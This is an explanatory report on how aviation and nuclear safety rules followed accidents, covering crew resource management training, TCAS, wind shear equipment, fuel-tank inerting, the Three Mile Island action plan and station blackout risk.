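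The FAA used these figures as an upper bound on what the training could do for charter operators, but the figures don't establish one. About 35 percent of airline pilots were already receiving CRM training by 1995. The "before" period therefore includes many trained crews, so the comparison could understate the effect. Other safety improvements after 1997 could have made the effect look larger than it was. If 25 percent is about right, the training fell far short of the 75 percent it needed to pay for itself at the larger airlines.

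Researchers have therefore relied on indirect measures, each with its own weakness:

| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Reports of minor incidents | Reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows how many incidents go unreported |
| Pilots' attitudes | People do not always act on what they believe |
| Graded simulator flights | Crews may cooperate well only because an examiner is watching |
| Observed airline flights | Crews may still behave differently in front of an observer |

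Helmreich and colleagues prefer to evaluate CRM training by observing flights in which crews cannot be penalised for what they do. These observations showed that the training produced the desired changes in behaviour when it included simulator sessions and regular refreshers. Surveys at several organisations also found that attitudes improved, and crews rated the training as effective. Helmreich's department had publicly supported the 1995 rule, so these researchers had a stake in the results, but they also reported many of the training's failures.

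Some of the improvement in pilots' acceptance of CRM's basic ideas had faded when the researchers surveyed them again several years after their first course, even among those who had taken refreshers. The researchers didn't know why but suggested that managers and examiners may not have supported the training enough, and that courses extended to cabin crew and other staff may have become too general. Pilots also seemed to have lost sight of the training's purpose. When asked what CRM was, they typically said it was training to help them work together better and didn't mention errors.

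A small group of pilots at every airline rejected the training, and remedial courses did little to change their minds. Even pilots who accepted it did not always follow it. Many courses taught crews to confirm changes to the flight computer with each other and to fly manually when they were very busy, but a significant share of the pilots researchers observed did neither.

The training also worked less well in countries where people defer strongly to authority, such as China and many in Latin America. Junior pilots there were reluctant to challenge a captain because it seemed disrespectful, so an American course that told them to be more assertive could have little effect. But these cultures often value the group highly, which could make lessons on teamwork easier to accept than in the United States. Some airlines adapted their courses accordingly, and Malaysia's national airline made national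 culture part of its training.

Courses were less effective even when one US airline bought them from another, because they did not reflect the buyer's culture and operations. This supports the FAA's decision to let each company design its own training. It also raises doubts about how much the smallest charter operators gained from the 2011 rule, since the FAA expected them to spend an average of only $680 developing a programme.

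## Safety rules that waited for an accident

A crash prompted nearly every step in the adoption of crew resource management training, from Portland in 1978 to the charter accident at Eveleth in 2002. Critics of the FAA think most aviation rules come about this way and call it the tombstone pattern. A more neutral name is *accident-triggered adoption*, meaning that people know of a hazard and have a measure against it, but the measure comes into general use only after a fatal or alarming accident.

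Some rules that follow a crash don't fit this description, because nobody had recognised the danger beforehand or because engineers still had to find a remedy. The claim that a rule waited for an accident is also hard to check, since it assumes that the rule would have come much later without one.

### Why a crash can move a rule

An airliner crash gets national attention that scattered road deaths do not, and it gives many bereaved families a common cause. Congress can respond by ordering the regulator to issue a rule by a certain date, which leaves it much less freedom to wait.

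Liability can speed up or slow down the adoption of safety equipment. An airline that did not install an available device is in a weak position in court after a crash the device might have prevented, but using new equipment also brings legal risks. When the FAA proposed to require collision-avoidance equipment in 1987, some commenters wanted the government to cover airlines' liability for using it. Others wanted immunity for pilots who followed or ignored its commands. The agency refused both requests.

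Accidents also change the cost-benefit analysis, because past deaths are easier to count than predicted ones. In *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements* (1988), for example, the FAA divided the losses from 17 accidents between 1972 and 1986 by the number of flights, which gave $4.34 per flight. At that rate, the flights forecast for 1990 to 2004 would produce $451.8 million in avoidable losses, after discounting. The rule would cost $246.5 million, so it had to prevent 55 percent of those losses to pay for itself.

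Two of those crashes, at New Orleans in 1982 and Dallas in 1985, killed 290 people. The same calculation done at the start of 1982 would have left both out and made the rule look much less worthwhile, although the weather was just as dangerous.

### Five cases

| Measure | Early warning | Available remedy | Accident | Final rule | Last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Grand Canyon, 1956 | Transponder-based system, demonstrated 1974 | Cerritos, August 1986, 82 deaths | January 1989 | December 1993 |
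| Wind shear equipment | New York, 1975 | Onboard warning device, approved by 1985 | Dallas, August 1985, 137 deaths | September 1988 | 1993 |
| Fuel-tank inerting | Elkton, Maryland, 1963 | Nitrogen system, flight-tested in the early 1970s | TWA 800, July 1996, 230 deaths | July 2008 | December 2017 |
| Ground-proximity warning | Crashes into terrain in the 1960s | Working device by the early 1970s | TWA 514, December 1974, 92 deaths | December 1974 | December 1975 |
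| Protection of reactor cables from fire | San Onofre, 1968 | Separated cables, fire-resistant seals | Browns Ferry, March 1975, no deaths | November 1980 | Varied by plant |

Ground-proximity warning was by far the fastest to reach general use. The device measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter and sounds an alarm when the aircraft is approaching the ground too quickly. After TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, the FAA took less than a month to issue a rule requiring the device.

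At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam around electrical cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Nobody died, but the accident led to a fire safety rule five years later. Many plants then obtained exemptions from parts of it.

### Collision avoidance: 37 years from Grand Canyon to full compliance

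In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident a major factor in the creation of the agency two years later. The collision also led the airlines to start looking for a device that would warn pilots of other aircraft.

For a long time, there was no good collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that the FAA itself did not start developing the technology until 1971. The three systems the FAA evaluated by 1975 worked poorly in crowded airspace and required every aircraft to carry special equipment.

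A better approach was to use the transponder, a radio that answers signals from air traffic control radar. Most aircraft already had one, so an airliner with a transponder-based system would immediately be protected from most other traffic. Engineers first demonstrated such a system in 1974, but it caused too much radio interference in busy areas. In 1981 the FAA chose an improved design, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The airliner version, TCAS II, shows nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb or descend, typically when a collision is less than 25 seconds away. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that the pilots do not both climb.

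Whether the FAA could have acted sooner is disputed. James Pope told the agency that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while it developed TCAS and neglected a rival system that was ready. The FAA replied that the General Accounting Office had investigated these allegations twice and found them baseless. The rival system also did not rely on transponders, which was a serious weakness if it meant that an airliner was protected only from aircraft carrying the same equipment.

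On August 31, 1986, a small Piper and an Aeromexico jet collided over Cerritos, California. Until then, the FAA had let manufacturers and airlines decide whether to adopt TCAS, a collision-warning system. Nineteen days after the collision, FAA administrator Donald Engen announced that the agency would require it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners* (1986). An unnamed official admitted that no private company had seriously tried to develop and sell such a system.

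At Cerritos, TCAS II could have alerted the jet's crew to a nearby aircraft but could not have given them instructions to climb or descend, because the Piper's transponder did not report its altitude. In June 1988 the FAA therefore issued a separate rule requiring altitude-reporting transponders in busy airspace.

The FAA proposed requiring TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, in August 1987. In December, Congress ordered it onto every airliner with more than 30 seats, and the FAA interpreted the law as setting a deadline of December 30, 1991. About half of the 70 commenters on the proposal were worried about the schedule, but the FAA answered that it could not contradict the law. Some commenters wanted to wait for more test results. In a six-month trial, two United jets flew 2,066 hours and received 68 commands to climb or descend, about one every 30 hours. In late 1989, Congress allowed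 an extension of up to two years, and the FAA moved the final deadline to December 30, 1993 (Federal Register, 1994).

The rule might well have failed an ordinary cost-benefit test. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) explains that the agency first forecast collisions with a model in which risk grows with the square of traffic, as the number of possible pairs of aircraft does. It later decided that air traffic control was too complex for such a simple model, and turned to the two collisions of large aircraft in the recent past. If two is the expected number for the next period, the chance of at least two more is

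*P* = 1 − *e*⁻²(1 + 2) ≈ 0.59

The FAA estimated that two to seven collisions would occur over 15 years without TCAS. Preventing them would be worth $207 million to $724 million, or about $103 million per collision. TCAS would cost the large airlines $563 million, so it would have to prevent between five and six collisions to break even, nearly three times as many as had occurred in the previous 15 years. The FAA said its analysis was only for information because Congress had already decided to require TCAS.

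### Wind shear: a rule already under way

Wind shear is a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction over a short distance. One of its most dangerous forms is the *microburst*, a small column of sinking air that spreads out in all directions when it reaches the ground. An aircraft coming in to land first meets a headwind, which raises its airspeed, and the pilot may reduce power in response. Seconds later the aircraft enters the downdraft and then a tailwind, so it loses speed and height close to the ground.

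Theodore Fujita of the University of Chicago named the microburst. His work grew out of the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 66 at New York in June 1975, which killed 113 people. Other meteorologists believed that downdrafts weakened before they reached the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Field studies, including one near Denver in 1982, later provided much better evidence of microbursts.

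The FAA started installing wind sensors at airports after the 1975 crash, and in May 1979 it asked for comments on requiring equipment in aircraft. It took eight more years to publish a proposal. In the meantime, a Pan Am jet crashed in a microburst at New Orleans, killing 153 people.

Delta Flight 191 flew into a microburst on its approach to Dallas on August 2, 1985. It lost 44 knots of airspeed in ten seconds, recovered briefly, then met a stronger disturbance and hit the ground more than a mile short of the runway. The airport's sensors could not have warned the crew in time. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1011* reports that the agency had approved an onboard warning device before the accident and was already working to require such equipment, but few aircraft had it. The crash therefore probably sped up the rule rather than causing it.

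The 1988 rule required wind shear warning equipment, along with instruments that guide the pilot out of the wind shear. The devices then available were *reactive*, meaning they sounded an alarm only once the aircraft was in the wind shear. Some commenters wanted to wait for *predictive* systems, which would detect wind shear ahead of the aircraft. The FAA refused because it thought these were at least ten years away. Predictive systems entered airline service in 1994, about six years later, but waiting for them would still have left pilots without any onboard warning for longer.

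Pilots benefited from training before the rule took effect. By 1988, about 80 percent of the affected airlines already used simulators to teach pilots how to escape wind shear. On July 11 of that year, four United flights in a row encountered microbursts at Denver, and each crew broke off its approach.

Airlines needed the same mechanics and hangar time to comply with both the wind shear and TCAS rules. The FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) let them install both at once, as late as 1993. It also dropped the guidance requirement for older aircraft, which were expensive to retrofit and might have only five to ten years left in service. The NTSB opposed this exemption and saw no need for more time to assess wind shear equipment. The delay was a side effect of making rules in response to accidents, because crashes a year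 apart had led to two large refits with overlapping deadlines.

### Fuel tanks: an accident was not enough

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on July 17, 1996. Fuel vapour had ignited in its nearly empty centre tank, which was heated by air-conditioning units beneath it. The NTSB never identified the source of the spark with certainty, but considered a short circuit most likely.

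The hazard was well known. In 1963 lightning had ignited the fuel vapour in a Pan Am jet over Elkton, Maryland, killing 81 people. In 1990 a centre tank exploded in a Philippine Airlines 737 on the ground at Manila, killing eight. A remedy called *inerting* was also known. It replaces much of the air above the fuel with nitrogen so that the vapour cannot burn. The FAA had flight-tested it on a DC-9 in the early 1970s, and the US Air Force used it on its C-5 transports. For airliners, however, the FAA relied on keeping sparks out of the tanks.

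In December 1996, five months after the TWA explosion, the NTSB recommended that the FAA consider inerting. Industry advisory groups reported in 1998 and 2001 that inerting would cost far more than it was worth. In 2001 the FAA ordered manufacturers to look again for possible ignition sources, which was a stricter version of its old approach.

The obstacle was largely technical, because earlier designs needed tanks of liquid nitrogen or heavy compressors. Around 2002, FAA engineers showed that a much simpler system could work. It passes air from the engines through bundles of hollow fibres that separate out the nitrogen, and it only has to bring the oxygen in the fuel tank down to about 12 percent. The agency proposed a rule in 2005 and issued it in July 2008 as *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes*. Airlines had until the end of 2017 to finish refitting existing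 aircraft.

The TWA explosion renewed interest in fuel-tank inerting and gave engineers a reason to work on it, but the FAA did not require it until the price had fallen. The rule came 12 years after the explosion, and its last deadline was 21 years after the explosion.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The technology in dispute since then is ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives other aircraft's positions and shows them to the pilot. In 2010 the FAA ordered aircraft in busy airspace to have ADS-B Out by 2020 but left ADS-B In optional. The NTSB repeatedly recommended requiring both.

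The helicopter's transmitter was off, and investigators found that it would not have worked anyway. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy nonetheless says that receivers in both aircraft would have prevented the collision, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). This is plausible because the jet was transmitting, so a receiver in the helicopter could have shown it to the crew. TCAS could not substitute for a receiver because it gives no climb or descend commands below about 1,000 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 300.

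The FAA used its existing powers quickly. In March 2025 it permanently closed the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened and restricted other helicopter flights near the airport. It did not require receivers, so the families and the NTSB turned to Congress.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require receivers. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under an expedited procedure (AAAE, *Airport Alert*, 2026). Early drafts of the House's own bill, the ALERT Act, left the details of the receiver requirement to later FAA decisions (DLA Piper, *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act*, 2026). The version that passed in April, by 396 to 10, set a deadline of December 31, 2031.

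Negotiators then spent months resolving the differences, especially over military aircraft. On December 7, 2026, they announced a final agreement, summarised in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026). The agreement keeps the 2031 deadline and covers nearly all aircraft that are already required to have a transmitter. Military aircraft would have to keep their transmitters on during routine and training flights, but special missions would remain exempt. The agreement is not yet law, but its sponsors expect both chambers to vote on it as part of a year-end package.

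If the deadline holds, receivers will become compulsory almost seven years after the collision and 21 years after the FAA decided to require only transmitters. TCAS reached full compliance a little over seven years after Cerritos.

### Is the pattern real?

A list of well-known cases will exaggerate how often safety rules wait for an accident, because people remember rules that followed a famous crash more readily than rules that followed a routine engineering review. No single disaster prompted the rules requiring stability control in cars or ADS-B transmitters in aircraft. The FAA wanted ADS-B mainly to modernise air traffic control.

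When accidents are common, almost any rule will come soon after one. If accidents of a certain kind happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of at least one in the *T* years before any given date is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*rT*)

There were 17 wind shear accidents in 15 years, or 1.13 per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any three-year period is 97 percent, so the rule's arrival three years after Delta 191 is weak evidence that the crash prompted it. There were only two large-aircraft collisions in 15 years, so the same chance for them is 33 percent. The Cerritos case is stronger still because the FAA reversed its policy within three weeks and cited the collision as part of the reason.

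Many accidents, however, did not lead to a rule, including the fuel-tank explosions of 1963 and 1990. A collision over San Diego in 1978 killed 144 people, but the FAA did not require collision-avoidance equipment for another decade. The crash at Eveleth killed US senator Paul Wellstone, but crew training did not become compulsory for charter pilots for more than ten years.

Political scientists call such accidents *focusing events*, meaning sudden, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political moment come together. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect depended heavily on whether organised groups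 were ready to use them. The aviation cases fit Kingdon's argument well. The Grand Canyon collision happened before a workable device existed, and the Cerritos collision happened when TCAS was nearly ready. An affordable solution for fuel tanks arrived six years after the disaster.

The NTSB has long reported that recipients act on more than 80 percent of its recommendations, but that figure doesn't measure how long they take. Its recommendations on crew training, first for airlines and later for charter operators, each took between seven and eight years to become rules, and its recommendation on fuel-tank inerting took more than eleven. These are slow cases, since many recommendations are only for an inspection or a change to a manual, and the FAA can often act on those without a long rulemaking.

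The evidence suggests that a crash can bring a rule forward, sometimes by years, when a remedy is nearly ready and affordable, but does much less when the remedy is still expensive or unproven. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima also prompted new requirements for reactors, so the pattern is not limited to aviation.

### Learning from flights that land safely

Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The case helped persuade the FAA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in 1975. Pilots, controllers and others voluntarily report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names. NASA runs the system because people might not admit errors to the agency that can punish them. Those who promptly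 report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

Airlines later began to routinely analyze data recorded on ordinary flights, looking for warning signs such as approaches that are too fast or too steep. Crew training had been hard to evaluate because accidents are so rare. Flight data partly solves this problem, because an airline can find hundreds of poor approaches in the time it takes the whole industry to have one crash. In 2001 the FAA restricted when it could use this data to punish airlines and pilots, which made airlines more willing to share it.

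Since the late 1990s, government and industry have worked through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to choose safety measures based on accident and incident data. Airlines have adopted many of these measures without a rule requiring them. The team estimates that the risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and the new equipment rules account for part of that fall.

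These programmes can give a warning before anyone dies, but somebody still has to act on it. After the Washington collision, the NTSB searched existing records for October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National came within about a mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. If the FAA had been required to review the helicopter route after ten of these closer encounters, it would probably have begun in early 2022, almost three years before the collision.

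## The Three Mile Island action plan: carrying out a long list of repairs

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, the worst at a US commercial nuclear plant, also followed a close call that other plants had not learned from. In response, the NRC drew up an action plan of 176 items, ranging from new gauges to changes in its own management. By November 1980 it had told utilities which items they had to carry out. By September 1993 utilities had finished more than 99 percent of that work, but about a quarter of reactors still had some left, and one reactor's owner was still reporting on its items in 2007.

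### A stuck valve and an earlier warning

Three Mile Island had pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water around the fuel under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. The accident began in Unit 2 when the pumps that supplied its steam generators stopped and the reactor's pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators mistakenly took this to mean that the valve had closed.

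Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. That level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. Fearing that the system would overfill, the operators sharply cut the emergency flow within about five minutes. The leak continued for more than two hours, until someone closed the backup valve. About half of the fuel melted, but little radiation escaped.

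Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor also built by Babcock & Wilcox, had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose and the operators stopped the emergency water. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, before any fuel was damaged.

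Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated the Davis-Besse event. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company, warned colleagues that a similar event at full power could damage the fuel. He proposed telling operators when they could safely reduce the flow. Others at the company worried about side effects, and they had not settled the question when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that nobody had told other plants what the Davis-Besse operators should have done.

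The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. Most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures, according to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980). The NRC had known of many of these problems for some time but had not considered most of them important.

After the accident, the NRC quickly began sending instructions to plants, issuing nine bulletins between April 1 and July 26, 1979. In an early one, it told operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep the emergency pumps running until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Dunn had wanted to send out much the same advice more than a year before.

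### From investigations to requirements

An NRC task force published its first recommendations in July 1979, and the NRC told utilities to carry them out in two stages over 16 months. It also warned the utilities to expect further requirements as other investigations finished.

The NRC published the full action plan in May 1980. Four of its chapters gave tasks to utilities or to the agency's staff, in areas such as operator training, control rooms and reactor design. The fifth dealt with the NRC's own policy and organisation. It originally listed 17 actions for the commissioners, which the staff later grouped into seven subjects, according to the NRC's *TMI Action Plan Items*.

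GAO reviewed a draft of the plan in *Do NRC Plans Adequately Address Regulatory Deficiencies*, which called the proposed actions appropriate but warned that the NRC was "stretching its resources very thinly" and relying heavily on industry. A budget cut or another major accident could seriously disrupt the work.

The plan did not yet require utilities to do anything. The requirements came in November 1980 with the NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements*, usually known as NUREG-0737. It contained only the items that the commissioners had approved for use at plants. For each item, it set out which reactors had to comply, when, and how the NRC would review the work. The NRC therefore took 20 months to issue detailed requirements after the accident, compared with about eight years between the Eveleth accident and the training rule for charter pilots.

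Many of the other items never became requirements. The NRC's record of their outcomes includes 11 proposals for more detailed quality assurance rules, of which the agency acted on four and dropped seven. It also moved three tasks on cooling a reactor after shutdown into a broader study already under way. A low completion rate for the whole plan would therefore not necessarily mean that utilities had ignored known repairs.

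### An advisor, a gauge and a control room

One of the fastest changes was to give each shift a technical advisor, someone with engineering training who could help operators understand an unusual event. The task force recommended this in July 1979. The NRC wanted advisors on duty by January 1980 and fully trained a year later. Utilities could meet the first deadline by reassigning engineers they already employed, without altering the plant. The NRC saw the advisors partly as a stopgap until operators had better training and better control rooms.

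New instruments took longer, although the NRC began with a simple one. Three Mile Island's operators could read the water's temperature and pressure, but they had no display showing how close it was to boiling. That margin is

*M* = *T*_boil(*p*) − *T*

where *T* is the water's temperature and *T*_boil(*p*) is its boiling point at pressure *p*. At 2,200 pounds per square inch, close to the reactor's normal pressure, water boils at about 650°F. Water at 600°F then has a margin of 50 degrees. If the pressure falls to 1,300 pounds, the boiling point drops to about 577°F, and the same water boils. A meter that calculates this margin needs only measurements that plants already make.

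The NRC wanted further instruments to show when the fuel was losing its cooling, such as a gauge of the water level inside the reactor vessel. Manufacturers of pressurised-water reactors had to develop a gauge that would work in the heat and radiation of an accident. Utilities then had to install it and train operators to use it.

The control-room design reviews were slower still. More than 100 alarms had sounded early in the accident, and operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. In a review, a utility listed what its operators would have to do in an emergency and checked whether the controls and displays suited those tasks. It then decided which problems to correct, sent its plans to the NRC and altered the control room. In December 1982 the NRC asked each utility to propose its own schedule.

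By September 1993, more than 14 years after the accident, these four measures were at very different stages. The figures come from the NRC's *Status of Safety Issues at Licensed Plants* (1993), which covers 109 reactors.

| Measure | Reactors with work unfinished |
|---|---|
| Shift technical advisor | 0 |
| Meter showing the margin to boiling | 0 |
| Further instruments to detect poor cooling | 4 |
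| Control-room design review | 21 |

Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama was one of the slowest. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), sent the NRC a plan for correcting the control room in December 1986. TVA's *Control Room Design Review (CRDR)* (1996) shows that TVA and the NRC were still corresponding about the plan more than nine years later. TVA had shut down all three Browns Ferry reactors in March 1985 to correct other problems, so this case is not typical.

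### The audit of 1985

GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985) reviewed the progress of both the NRC and utilities in carrying out the plan. Their progress is hard to compare because utilities mostly had defined requirements with dates, while the NRC's own tasks included research and policy questions with no obvious end point. The NRC could also take action against a plant that missed its deadlines, but nobody had the same power to hold the NRC to its schedule.

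GAO recommended that the NRC report to Congress on all 176 items. The NRC did so in January 1987, 18 months after the audit.

### Why the work slipped

Staff time was one limit, because NRC staff had to write the requirements, review each utility's proposals and check the results. By 1993, 78 of the requirements called for an inspector to verify the work, which meant 5,992 checks across the 109 reactors. The agency also had to share responsibility for improving operator training with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up after the accident. GAO's *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities* (1982) recommended a specific agreement between the two on who would do what.

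The reactors also differed too much for one set of repairs to suit them all. The number of requirements per reactor ranged from 104 at Big Rock Point in Michigan to 128 at several newer ones. Some requirements applied only to the seven reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, and one applied to Big Rock Point alone. Many reactors needed their own engineering studies, whereas a carmaker can design stability control once and fit it to hundreds of thousands of identical cars.

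Much of the equipment could be installed only while the reactor was shut down, and utilities prefer to do such work when they refuel. If a reactor refuels every 18 months, a part that arrives a month late may have to wait another 17 months to be installed. In 1993, the NRC named rescheduled refuelling outages and the long shutdown at Browns Ferry as major causes of the remaining delays.

Some tasks required knowledge that nobody had yet, so the plan included research on how fuel behaves when badly damaged, what happens when a core melts, and whether burning hydrogen could break the building around the reactor. According to the NRC's record, it never formally resolved these three tasks. In 2011 the agency decided to take no further action on items of this type in its programme for generic safety issues, although it had studied severe accidents extensively in other programmes.

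### Ranking the safety issues

In 1983 the NRC merged the plan's unfinished tasks into its list of *generic safety issues*, possible weaknesses that affect several reactors or a whole class of them. It had published its programme for such issues in January 1978, after Congress required a plan for the most serious ones. The list already included station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant.

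Merging the lists made sense because the same engineers worked on both, and discovering a weakness at Three Mile Island did not make it more dangerous. But the merger made it harder to track the plan's overall progress, which helps explain why GAO asked for a separate account.

The NRC ranked each issue as high, medium, low or drop. A high ranking called for a concentrated effort to resolve the issue as early as practical, while "drop" meant that the agency would stop work on it. Part of the ranking was a score that compared the benefit of a likely remedy with its cost. In simplified form, the score is

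*S* = *N* × *T* × *F* × *R* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of reactors affected, *T* is their average remaining life in years, and *F* is the reduction in serious accidents per reactor per year. *R* is the public's total radiation dose from one such accident, in *person-rem* (everyone's individual doses in rem, added together). *C* is the total cost in millions of dollars.

Suppose a new valve would suit 50 reactors with 25 years left to run. It would prevent one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, and each accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem. The valves would be expected to avoid 50 × 25 × 0.00001 × 2,000,000 = 25,000 person-rem. If they cost $25 million in total, the score is 1,000 person-rem avoided per million dollars. The NRC also considered the size of the risk, so a cheap fix for a trivial problem would not rank high.

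These scores were rough because the staff had to assume a remedy before anyone had designed it, and because accident frequencies are hard to estimate. The NRC called the scores tentative and did not intend them to justify a new requirement. It also left out of the ranking the items it had already imposed through NUREG-0737. The ranking could therefore help NRC staff decide which open questions to study, but it could not help a utility decide which of more than 100 required changes to make first.

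GAO's *Management Weaknesses Affect Nuclear Regulatory Commission Efforts To Address Safety Issues* (1984) found that the NRC was resolving generic issues faster than before, but that new issues from Three Mile Island and elsewhere had left it with a larger backlog.

### When the work ended

In March 1990 the NRC promised Representative Edward Markey regular reports on the plan. By September 1993, utilities had closed 12,837 of 12,898 items (99.5 percent), where an item is one requirement at one reactor. Eighty-two of the 109 reactors had no items left. Browns Ferry Units 1 and 3 accounted for 34 of the 61 open items, and the other 27 were spread over 25 reactors.

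The remaining work kept slipping. In June 1989, utilities' schedules for it extended to 1997. The NRC compared those schedules with the position four years later:

| Date | Open items expected in June 1989 | Open items, as of September 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 31 | 61 (actual) |
| December 1994 | 15 | 38 (expected) |
| December 1995 | 14 | 16 (expected) |
| December 1996 | 12 | 15 (expected) |
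| December 1997 | 0 | 0 (expected) |

In September 1993, twice as many items were open as utilities had forecast, but the utilities still expected to finish by the end of 1997. Fifteen of the open items were at Browns Ferry Unit 1, which stayed shut until 2007. The NRC required TVA to resolve the unit's action plan items before restarting it. TVA's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant (BFN)* (2007) shows that TVA was still sending updates on them in April 2007. TVA restarted the reactor on May 22 (TVA, 2007).

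The last reactor to comply, TVA's Unit 1, did so 28 years after the accident, mainly because TVA chose to leave it shut and later revive it. A reactor that isn't running poses much less risk, and TVA had little reason to spend money on a control room that nobody was using. Three-quarters of reactors had finished everything by September 1993, so a better estimate of how long the plan took at a typical reactor is less than 15 years.

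### How much the plan changed

By the 1993 count, utilities had completed about 118 items per reactor, though not all of these were repairs. Some items involved submitting a test programme, describing a planned instrument or revising a plant's operating limits, and fewer than half needed an inspector's check. The count also includes reactors that opened after the accident, whose builders could include many of the changes in the original design. Even so, utilities had put advisors on shift, changed emergency procedures and installed new equipment at dozens of working reactors.

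The danger caused by the delays is harder to assess. The NRC concluded in 1993 that the delays posed no threat to the public. It said it let reactors run with unfinished items only if the utility had taken adequate interim measures or the risk was acceptable. The agency was judging its own programme, but the claim is plausible for many items, since advisors and better procedures gave operators some protection while they waited for new equipment.

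Completion percentages can overstate progress because they count a written report and a rebuilt control panel equally. In 1993 the plan was 99.5 percent complete, but about a fifth of the country's reactors had not finished correcting their control rooms. Misleading displays had helped cause the accident, and control-room reviews made up 21 of the last 61 items.

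## Station blackout: a known risk from 1975 to Fukushima

The repairs after Three Mile Island mostly dealt with weaknesses the accident had exposed, but analysts identified the danger of station blackout, a total loss of alternating current, before it had damaged any reactor. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to it in 1975, and in 1988 the NRC required every US plant to be able to survive a blackout for a set time, in practice four or eight hours. In 2011 a blackout at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lasted nine days, and three reactors melted down.

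### How a reactor without power overheats

Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive atoms it has produced keep decaying and giving off heat. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 40 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly a tonne of water a minute. Unless pumps, most of them electric, replace that water, the fuel is eventually uncovered and melts at about 5,000°F.

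Plants also have some cooling that works without alternating current. In a pressurised-water reactor, steam can drive a pump that feeds water to the steam generators, and operators release the steam into the air. Most boiling-water reactors have a similar pump, but they send the used steam into a large pool inside the building.

These systems can run only for a limited time, as Baranowsky explains in *Evaluation of Station Blackout Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants* (1988), the NRC's main technical study of the problem. The instruments and controls run on batteries, which can't be recharged during a blackout. Water tanks run low, rooms heat up without ventilation, and the seals on the main coolant pumps may leak. In a boiling-water reactor, the pool that condenses the steam may become too hot to do so safely. If the steam-driven cooling fails at the start, the core can lose its cooling within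 about two hours. If it works, operators have several more hours to restore power.

### What the 1975 study found

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was. Earlier attempts had been unconvincing. For example, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who met Rasmussen about the project, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

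Rasmussen's team used *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to individual parts, such as pumps, valves and power supplies. Engineers at Bell Labs had developed them for missiles in 1962. An analyst can combine the failure rates along each branch to estimate how often the whole system will fail and which parts matter most. This approach is now called probabilistic risk assessment. The team's study took three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

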